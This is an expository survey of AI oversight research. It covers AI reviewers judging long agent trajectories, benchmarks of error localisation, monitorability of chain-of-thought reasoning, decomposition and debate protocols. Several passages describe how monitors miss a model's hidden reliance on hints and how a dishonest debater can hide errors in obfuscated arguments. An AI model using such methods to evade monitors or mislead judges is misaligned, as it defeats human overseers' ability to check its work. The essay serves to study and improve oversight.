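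Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is teachers' pay. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested. One ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave students the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating.

If the land-record clerks are paid per entry, they will type fast and stop rereading difficult handwriting. The manager can correct this by checking a sample of entries and paying for accuracy too. The tax lawyer's manager has no such remedy. A fee per opinion rewards speed, and a bonus for each completed merger rewards approving mergers. A penalty for each opinion the tax authority overturns encourages the lawyer to reject sound mergers. A fixed fee avoids these distortions but leaves the manager relying on the lawyer's own standards.

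Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing work so that one person has strong incentives to do the tasks that are easy to measure, and another does the rest for steadier pay. They cite research showing that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when some of the work is hard to measure. Like Eisenhardt's results, this is evidence about how firms organise work, not how accurately anyone judges it.

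### Passing hard problems upwards

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model in which a hierarchy exists to save experts' time. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the others to a manager, who knows more. If the manager can't solve a problem either, the manager passes it up another level. The firm doesn't need to know in advance who can solve which problem, and the experts at the top see only the few problems that no one below them could solve.

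Suppose each worker meets *m* problems a day and can solve a share *q* of them, and each question takes up a fraction *h* of the manager's day. One manager can then support

n = 1 / (m · h · (1 − q))

workers. If workers meet ten problems a day and solve 90% of them, each asks one question a day. At half an hour per question, a manager with an eight-hour day can support 16 workers. If the workers solve only 80%, the number falls to eight.

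The 16 workers meet 160 problems a day and solve 144. If the manager's knowledge covers 99% of all problems, the manager solves about 14 of the remaining 16, leaving one or two unsolved. Adding workers or equally knowledgeable managers lets the firm handle more problems, but 1% of them still go unsolved. To reduce that share, someone at the top must learn more. In the model, a firm stops paying for knowledge when the next kind of problem is too rare to repay the cost of learning about it. A larger firm can afford rarer expertise because more people bring their problems to the same expert.

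Copying twice as many land records would therefore take about twice as many clerks and supervisors, but no new knowledge. Clerks would enter most records themselves and ask supervisors about the occasional unfamiliar abbreviation. The tax question would go straight to the top managers, and if none of them knew tax law, adding another layer of management wouldn't help. The firm would have to hire an expert or leave the question unanswered.

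In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey research based on this idea and conclude that early empirical work has confirmed many of its main implications. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard use the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises production by at least 30%. This estimate measures output, and to measure the accuracy of supervision, researchers would have to plant mistakes in the drafts that junior lawyers give to partners.

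The model also assumes that people know when a problem is beyond them, so the firm can see which problems remain unsolved. A clerk who confidently misreads an old abbreviation won't ask anyone about it. Many of the programmers who missed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were just as confident. If the tax lawyer makes such a mistake, the opinion looks ordinary, so the manager has no reason to seek a second one.

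## AI reviewers on long transcripts and hard problems

An AI model can give a second opinion on a piece of work for less than a dollar, and it doesn't get tired. METR already uses language models to help flag suspicious runs among the thousand or so in each evaluation. AI review could remove most of the problem of volume if the model stays accurate over a long transcript. It would help less with intellectually deep work, because a model that lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will miss it, just as a person would.

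A model reviewing an agent's work needs the user's instructions and the record of what the agent did. Some systems put the whole record into the model's context at once, often after shortening it. Others give the model tools for opening selected parts. The model may be asked to accept or reject the work, or to identify the step where a failed task went wrong. An overseer needs the verdict to decide whether to use the work, and the faulty step to decide how far back the agent must go to redo it.

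### Naming the step that caused a failure

*TrajDebug* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find the decisive error in 486 failed agent trajectories. The decisive error is the earliest step that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had got it right and continued correctly. Of the trajectories, 400 came from the benchmark τ²-Bench, where agents dealt with customers of an airline or a shop, and averaged 29 steps. The other 86 came from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change real software, and averaged 120 steps.

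Qi and colleagues simply asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the number of that step. The models answered correctly for 41.5% to 52.5% of the customer-service trajectories and 7% to 17% of the coding ones.

In one airline trajectory, a customer with $200 to spend wanted to move to business class, but upgrading both flights would have cost $408. The customer asked about upgrading only the outbound flight, and at step 25 of 49 the agent offered to do so for $152. The airline's rules, which the agent had from the start, require every flight in a booking to be in the same cabin. The booking system therefore charged business fares for both flights, the payment failed, and the agent spent most of the remaining steps trying other ways to pay. A reviewer who starts from the end of the record sees only payment problems. The mistake is shallow, since anyone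 who reads the offer next to the rule can spot it, but the two are far apart in the record, like the swapped arguments in a large code change.

Failed trajectories also contain many mistakes that aren't decisive. Qi and colleagues had three annotators go through 50 failed trajectories from older collections, with 1,373 steps in total, and counted a step as wrong only if all three agreed. They counted 381 wrong steps, of which 50 were the decisive errors. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (62%), 22 (7%) remained uncorrected but affected nothing afterwards, and 104 (31%) persisted to the end. Longer trajectories contained more of these mistakes, so a reviewer looking for the decisive error has both more to read and more other mistakes to rule out. The reviewer may also raise false alarms, because a mistake that the agent has already repaired is usually no reason to reject the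 work.

People also found the coding trajectories harder to diagnose. Three annotators labelled each trajectory, and Qi and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding.

The true difference is larger, because the coding figure leaves out the most confusing cases. The researchers dropped 24 of the 110 coding trajectories, those on which no two annotators chose the same step. Two annotators agreed 67% of the time on the remaining 86, which comes to about 52% over all 110, compared with 91% for customer service. The annotators had a lot of help reaching this level, since they could see the details of the failing tests and suggestions from three models.

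### How much of the difference comes from length?

The coding trajectories were four times as long as the customer-service ones, but they also differed in other ways.

A blind guess has a 3.4% chance of naming the right step out of 29 and a 0.8% chance out of 120. Qi and colleagues also report a looser score, which accepts the decisive step or any of the three before it. A blind guess hits one of four steps in 120 about as often as one step in 29, so the looser coding score is roughly comparable with the strict customer-service score. The seven models got 13% to 26% on the looser coding test, still far below the strict customer-service scores of 41.5% to 52.5%, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

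The models also didn't get the full records, because Qi and colleagues cut each one to 16,384 tokens, the word fragments that models read. In a coding trajectory of average length, that leaves about 137 tokens per step, or roughly 100 words. In some cases, the text a model needed may have been missing from its input. Length causes this problem, but a larger limit could reduce it without making the model a better judge.

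The kind of task matters too. Qi and colleagues ran the same test on several older collections:

| Failed trajectories | Average steps | Correct answers, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents assembled by an algorithm | 9 | 29–47% |
| Research questions (GAIA) | 29 | 20–35% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 29 | 42–53% |
| Teams of agents assembled by hand | 52 | 12–28% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 52 | 14–32% |
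| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 60 | 9–19% |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 120 | 7–17% |

The research questions and the customer-service tasks produced trajectories of almost exactly the same length, but the models did much worse on the research questions. Six of the seven models also did worse on the nine-step trajectories than on the 29-step customer-service ones, even though a random guess is more likely to be right among nine steps than among 29. But scores were low in every collection that averaged more than 50 steps, which suggests that length has an effect.

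Qi and colleagues also sorted trajectories into groups by length. Existing methods scored between 35% and 50% on the shortest trajectories and below 15% on the longest. These groups seem to combine the benchmarks, so the longest group would contain mostly coding, and the comparison would again mix the effect of length with that of subject.

The labelling process produced some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. Before the annotators started, three of the models suggested a decisive error for each trajectory. For this, they had the full record, the correct specification of the task and the details of the failing tests. Their suggestions matched the final labels far more often than their answers in the main test did:

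| Coding trajectories | Main test | With the full record and failure details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 31% |

The trajectories were equally long in both cases. Some of the improvement must come from seeing the full record, and some may come from annotators who adopted a model's suggestion. But a reviewer who knows which test failed also knows what to look for, which an overseer checking new work usually doesn't. That knowledge has more to do with depth than with length.

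### Reading one step at a time

Qi and colleagues designed a system, TrajDebug, to handle long records. A model first writes three summaries of each step, of up to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. It then checks the steps one by one, with nearby steps shown in more detail than distant ones. To report an error, the model must quote the wrong passage and the passage it contradicts. It groups reports of the same mistake, sets aside mistakes that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no visible effect on the outcome, and picks the decisive error from the rest.

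With the open model Qwen3-235B, this raised the average score across the seven collections from 25.7% to 34.1%, but used 40 times as many tokens. For a fair comparison, Qi and colleagues also asked the model the plain question 40 times, which used about the same number of tokens, and took the most common answer. This scored 29.6%. The model seems to have chosen the same wrong steps repeatedly, because if most of its misses had been random lapses, the most common of 40 answers would usually have been right.

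In 42% of its remaining failures, TrajDebug never detected the decisive error. In another 40%, it had the error on its shortlist but picked something else, and in the rest it detected the error but wrongly set it aside. When the right step was on the shortlist, the model chose it 45.5% of the time. By then it had the candidate errors and the quoted evidence, so most of the searching was over, but it still had to judge which of several real mistakes had made the task fail.

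An agent may not need an exact diagnosis to do better. Qi and colleagues gave the diagnoses to an agent before it retried its failed tasks, and its overall success rate rose from 78% to 89%. With less accurate diagnoses from a plain request, it rose to 87%. The study didn't include a retry without feedback, so some of the improvement may be luck on a second attempt.

### Accepting or rejecting a long recording

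Asking reviewers to accept or reject work is a better test of the effect of length in one respect, because a blind guess is as likely to be right on a long record as on a short one. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement on recordings of people using a computer, with a median of 121 steps. Professional annotators invented pairs of similar tasks and recorded themselves doing both. A recording that satisfies its own instruction usually fails the instruction for the other task. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the 115-step recording draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it correctly. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures.

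The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good work that the model accepts and the share of bad work that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. Lù and colleagues set aside some examples for developing judges and divided the rest into a hard set and an easy set. Three other models each judged every example eight times, and an example went into the hard set if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right.

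| | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of steps | 122 | 118 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 94.6% |

The two sets are almost equally long, so length can't explain the difference in accuracy between them. A model can also get more than 90% of its verdicts right on records of about 118 steps. The size of the difference is less informative, because the researchers chose the hard examples for being hard. But none of the models in the table helped choose them, so different models evidently struggle with the same examples. Lù and colleagues didn't compare accuracy on shorter and longer records, so length may still have an effect within each set.

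The hard examples aren't deep in the sense of requiring expertise. In 36% of the failures in the hard set, compared with 22% in the easy set, the person achieved the goal but also did something harmful or risky that nobody had asked for. The person missed the main goal altogether in 16% of the hard set's failures and 43% of the easy set's. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly accepted one example in which the person finished the project-management work and then posted to a channel for the entire staff. Anyone can see that this is the wrong channel, but a reviewer who only asks whether the work got done won't check where the message was posted.

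A model that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot scored 49%, no better than guessing, so the reviewer has to find the evidence earlier in the transcript.

Models that could choose what to look at scored higher in some cases and lower in others. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received every screenshot at reduced size, and 80.9% when it could open files itself with the coding tool Codex. It opened about 12 screenshots per recording. The open model Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% when it received everything and 70.4% with tools. Lù and colleagues also changed other things between these conditions, including image size, so the results don't show how much the choice of screenshots mattered.

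The two models' best scores also obscure how much stricter GPT-5.5 was than Qwen. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 90% of the bad work but also 28% of the good work, while Qwen without tools rejected only 61.5% of the bad work and 6% of the good. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told good work from bad, was nearly the same, at 1.86 for GPT-5.5 and 1.83 for Qwen.

A strict judge can leave people with a lot to check. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 recordings as hard as these, of which 50 are bad. GPT-5.5 would catch 45 of the 50 but also flag 268 good ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct. Using the model as a filter would still save time, because people would review 313 recordings instead of 1,000. The project's first human review took 1.7 hours per recording and a later stage took another 1.2, while GPT-5.5 needed about 40 cents' worth of computing. People would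 miss the five bad recordings that the model didn't flag, plus any they failed to recognise themselves.

Real agents might be easier or harder to judge than the benchmark's examples, which pair competent human work with a slightly wrong instruction. The benchmark therefore leaves out agents that crash, repeat themselves or drift slowly from their goal. Some of those failures are more obvious than a pentagon in place of a triangle, but drift may be harder to notice.

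### Judging proofs and research proposals

Mathematics should offer a clearer test of depth, because each step of a proof is either valid or not. ProcessBench (2024) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in worked solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Models at the time did worse on the olympiad problems, but those models are now long out of date. Olympiad solutions also tend to have more steps, so the benchmark doesn't fully separate depth from length. A cleaner test, as with code review, would use copies of the same flawed proof, some of them padded with pages of correct, routine algebra.

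A test of research judgement comes closer to keeping the reviewed work short. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, and revised them. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, so the proposals were short.

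Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when the first researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

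Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

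Models did much worse. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the weakest on 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so most models were indistinguishable from guessing. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks.

Baig and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five models in two versions of the test, and only Fable 5 improved with more effort in both. In the standard version, it went from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest. The other models' failures were probably not just due to carelessness, since more effort should have reduced that.

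Some of the errors came from biases that have little to do with insight. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these 18 pairs. An overseer could hide the question without knowing anything about AI safety.

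*TASTE* measures quick judgement, so the 77% doesn't mark the limit of what experts can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the benchmark calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with a day to look up earlier work.

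The larger uncertainty is whether the experts were right. Nobody has carried out the 135 projects, so the benchmark can only measure agreement with experts. A model that predicted which projects would succeed better than the researchers did could score badly. The test would be useful to an overseer who wants to replace a reviewer's opinion with a model's, but it can't show whether the model has good judgement on questions where the experts disagree, because Baig and colleagues had to remove those pairs.

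### When a model's reasoning tells the reviewer less

AI reviewers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This only works if the reasoning reveals what influenced the model. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured how this changes when models train by reinforcement learning. They put hints into questions that could sway the answer, and a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning to tell whether a hint had done so. The score is

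detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

In a pair of experiments, Xiong and colleagues trained copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They varied how long the model's answers could be during training in one experiment, and how hard the problems were in the other.

| Training problems | Longest answer allowed | Average score |
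|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4,096 tokens | 0.36 |
| Mixed | 6,144 tokens | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 8,192 tokens | 0.29 |
| Easy | 4,096 tokens | 0.39 |
| Hard | 4,096 tokens | 0.21 |

Both longer answers and harder problems made the model's reasoning less informative. The drop was larger for harder problems, but this doesn't show that difficulty matters more, because doubling the length and moving to harder problems aren't comparable changes. The result also comes from one small model, far weaker than the agents people now supervise.

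Xiong and colleagues suggest a different cause for each effect. With more room, the model may ramble or repeat itself, which makes the relevant passage harder to find. On hard problems, the model seldom found a right answer, so it got few rewards and never developed a consistent way of reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues also tested trained models on questions of different difficulty. The monitor did worse on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and worse on GPQA's specialist science questions than on easier science questions. Harder puzzles probably lead to longer reasoning, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Their explanation is that a model can write out how it solved an easy problem, but on a problem beyond its ability it may rely on the hint without saying so.

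If that is right, a reviewer with the time and expertise to follow every line can still fail on hard problems, because the record doesn't contain the reason for the answer. To find it, the reviewer would have to test the model directly, for example by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changes.

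## Splitting work into parts and judging debates

A reviewer who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge a small part of it. Most proposals for scalable oversight build on this. Some use decomposition, which splits the work, or the checking of it, into parts that people or models can judge separately. Others have a second AI system look for errors, so the reviewer only has to examine what it finds. Both approaches can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read, but they make judging easier only if the parts are simpler to judge than the whole.

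### Summaries of summaries

An early test of decomposition used novels that the human supervisors hadn't read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could then judge each summary against the section or summaries it was based on, without reading the whole book.

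Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its source. The first round produces 10,000 words of summaries, the second 1,000 and the third 100. Someone judging the final summary reads the 1,000 words from the second round instead of the whole novel. Checking every summary would mean reading 111,000 words, more than the book itself, but many people can share that work, and a developer can check a sample.

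The finished summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. That result is weak evidence about current models, but the method has a weakness that a better model might not remove. A remark in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 30. If the first summary leaves it out, nobody working from the later summaries can notice the omission. Recursive summarising therefore reduces how much each person reads but can make it harder to judge what is important, because no one sees the whole book.

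### A million steps without an error

Decomposition has worked best on an extremely long but very shallow task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, language models that had to list all the moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

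*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats each call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards responses that are very long or in the wrong format, since these often come from confused reasoning. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

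The voting works because the model is usually right and its mistakes are mostly random, so a wrong answer rarely collects several votes. If one response is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong responses agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of completing *s* steps correctly is

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^*k*)^(−*s*)

where *k* is the lead in votes that an answer needs. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that accepts the first answer has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. A lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%.

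The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. A task ten times as long as this one would cost about twelve times as much. The steps have to be small, however, because two responses that each contain fifty moves will seldom match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

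Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 23%. Even in this puzzle, a few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

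The prompt contained the strategy, so the experiment tests whether a system can carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues say they chose this design to separate execution from insight, and they leave open whether people can split every important problem into such small steps. MAKER removes nearly all of an overseer's checking on a long task, but it doesn't help with a step that the model usually gets wrong. Someone also has to choose the steps, which may be the deepest part of the work.

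### One disputed step out of a thousand

Debate instead lets an opponent choose what the reviewer looks at. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

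Suppose one system, the proposer, claims that a company can afford to repay a loan and supports this with a 1,000-step argument. Each step is a short statement that follows from a few earlier ones. A second system, the critic, reads the argument and objects to step 617, saying that the proposer used the wrong day's exchange rate to convert a payment from dollars to pounds. The judge reads step 617 and the two earlier steps it depends on, then looks up the rate. The proposer loses if the rate is wrong, and the critic loses if it is right. If the critic has no objection, the proposer's answer stands.

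At a minute per step, the judge needs about three minutes instead of nearly 17 hours. Adding steps doesn't protect a false conclusion, because the critic has to name only one bad step. If the argument is sound, a dishonest critic can't defeat it, because any step it names will pass the judge's check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a version of this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their theorem covers any yes-or-no question that a procedure can settle in *T* steps, some of which require a person's judgement. For each such question, there is a debate that the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than the procedure itself takes. The number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is.

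The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- A person with enough time could check the whole argument, step by step.
- Both AI systems can predict very accurately what a person would decide at any step.
- The human judgements are correct and don't vary.
- The judge can question separate copies of each system that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for a system to keep a false story consistent.

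The theorem therefore removes the problem of length by assuming that no single step is too deep for the judge.

A second theorem allows people's judgements to vary. Suppose the proposer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. The proposer must predict how likely a person is to call the study flawed, say 75%. If the critic disputes this prediction, human raters are asked whether the study is flawed, and the proposer wins if close enough to 75% of them say yes.

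This version requires that small changes in the judgements don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If shifting every judgement's probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than *K*δ, the number of human judgements grows with *K*². For an argument of 1,000 steps, *K* might be around 1,000, and the saving would disappear. The method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which here is about 32. The theorem describes how the work grows and isn't a practical procedure. Even with *K* equal to 1, the formula in the paper requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step.

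The caffeine example also shows a limit on how much debate can help with intellectually deep work. The debaters win by predicting what people will say, so if nearly all the raters share a blind spot about statistics, a proposer that predicts their mistake will win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list mistaken human judgement on some questions as an open problem.

### When a critic makes a step easier to judge

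Debate can reduce depth when it turns a hard question into a simpler one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI system that writes a large code change and another that reviews it. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coding system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewing system then disputes one call to a software library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the company's servers run a different version. A human can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

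The same could happen with the one-page proof that swaps a limit and an integral. If a critic presented a case in which the swap fails, the reviewer would only have to compute two areas and see that they differ, which takes much less knowledge than finding the gap in the proof. But a dispute over whether a test measures a model's honesty may never be settled by checking something as simple as a version number or an area.

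### When neither side can find the error

In the 1,000-step debate, the proposer writes out every step. For the code change, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. That can be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version an AI system can check is short.

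Recursive debate avoids writing everything out. The proposer splits its claim into, say, ten smaller claims. The critic picks one to dispute, the proposer splits that one into ten more, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge. Three rounds are enough to reach any one of 1,000 steps, but the critic has to know which claim to pick in each round.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters in *Debate update* (2020) and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats it as the main way a debate could reach a different answer from a full check.

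Suppose, for example, that the proposer claims a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can use a fast test to tell that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one claim is false but can only guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves into a range where everything the proposer says is true, and the proposer wins.

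Each of the smallest claims here is shallow, since anyone can check a possible factor by dividing. The critic fails because there are far too many claims for any computer to search. In recursive debate, the judge doesn't have to read a long argument, but someone still has to find the error in it.

### Asking how likely an error is

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, no longer requires the critic to find the error. A prover splits its claim into parts, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that part, and the prover gains if it was right about the direction and loses if it was wrong. A human judges only the last and smallest claim.

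Suppose an argument needs all ten of its parts to be true, exactly one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, so an obfuscated argument no longer helps it.

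The main theorem shows that a dishonest prover can't profit on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power, even if the argument is obfuscated. It also shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every part of its own argument and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

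A low ρ means that the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any small part of the evidence. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, at least a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10, because if each part is wrong in a different 10% of cases, the conclusion is always wrong. Long mathematical proofs tend to be fragile in this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to formal proof checkers.

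The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable way to split it up. This is safer than accepting a false argument, but an overseer could lose some of the most valuable work. Training also takes fewer debates when the argument is stable. With ten claims per round and three rounds, a critic that guesses would need about 1,000 debates to catch one hidden error. If ρ is 4, the prover-estimator method needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to get a useful training signal.

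The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. The procedure in the proof uses the correct answers, which the developers don't have. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that existing theory across the field doesn't address how to make sure a model learns the right function.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem because an earlier version defined stability in a way that didn't support the result.

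### Hiding the text or weakening the judge

Experiments on debate need a judge who knows less than the debaters. Researchers have mostly created this gap in two ways, which roughly match length and depth. Some let the debaters read a long text and hide it from the judge. Others show the judge everything but use a weaker model as the judge.

Early results were better when researchers hid the text from the judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When judges instead heard from a single adviser, called a consultant, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, more persuasive advice made them less accurate.

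In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate led to more accurate answers than asking the judge directly when the judge couldn't see the text the questions were about. The results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw the whole question. Debate beat a consultant arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every type of task, but this comparison is easier to win because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

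Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages that the judge couldn't see. This helps with long records, but it is little evidence that debate helps with hard reasoning. Using weak models as judges is also an imperfect way to test oversight of hard reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weak model may not follow arguments well enough to benefit from a debate, and that the gap between two models may not resemble the gap between people and a much more capable AI system.

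### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Newer experiments show that critics can help with difficulty as well as length, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic couldn't help by quoting text the judge couldn't see.

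| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

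The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The two small changes, −0.2 and +1.4, could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic helped mostly by getting the judge to reject more wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

A large gap in problem-solving ability wasn't necessary. The first pair in the table had one of the smallest gaps and gained 14 points, while the second had a larger gap and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judge also checked much less on its own after a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's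 view as testimony. These conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. Showing the judge a single independent critique gave most of the benefit and used fewer resources. Before relying on an AI critic, an overseer could therefore use problems with known answers to test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

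Critics also make mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. In that work, larger models were better critics, but their own output was harder to criticise, so critics may not keep up with the work they check as AI improves.

### What debate does for human judges

Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged pairs of claims about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft or "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three statements of up to 100 words each. The debates were short and the debaters had no hidden text to quote, so the main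 obstacle was the judges' lack of knowledge.

About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and about half with a false one. They chose the correct claim 41% of the time before the debate and 58% of the time afterwards. Advice from a single consultant didn't help. The improvement after debate suggests that debate can correct misconceptions, but the judges were still wrong about two times in five. When groups combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

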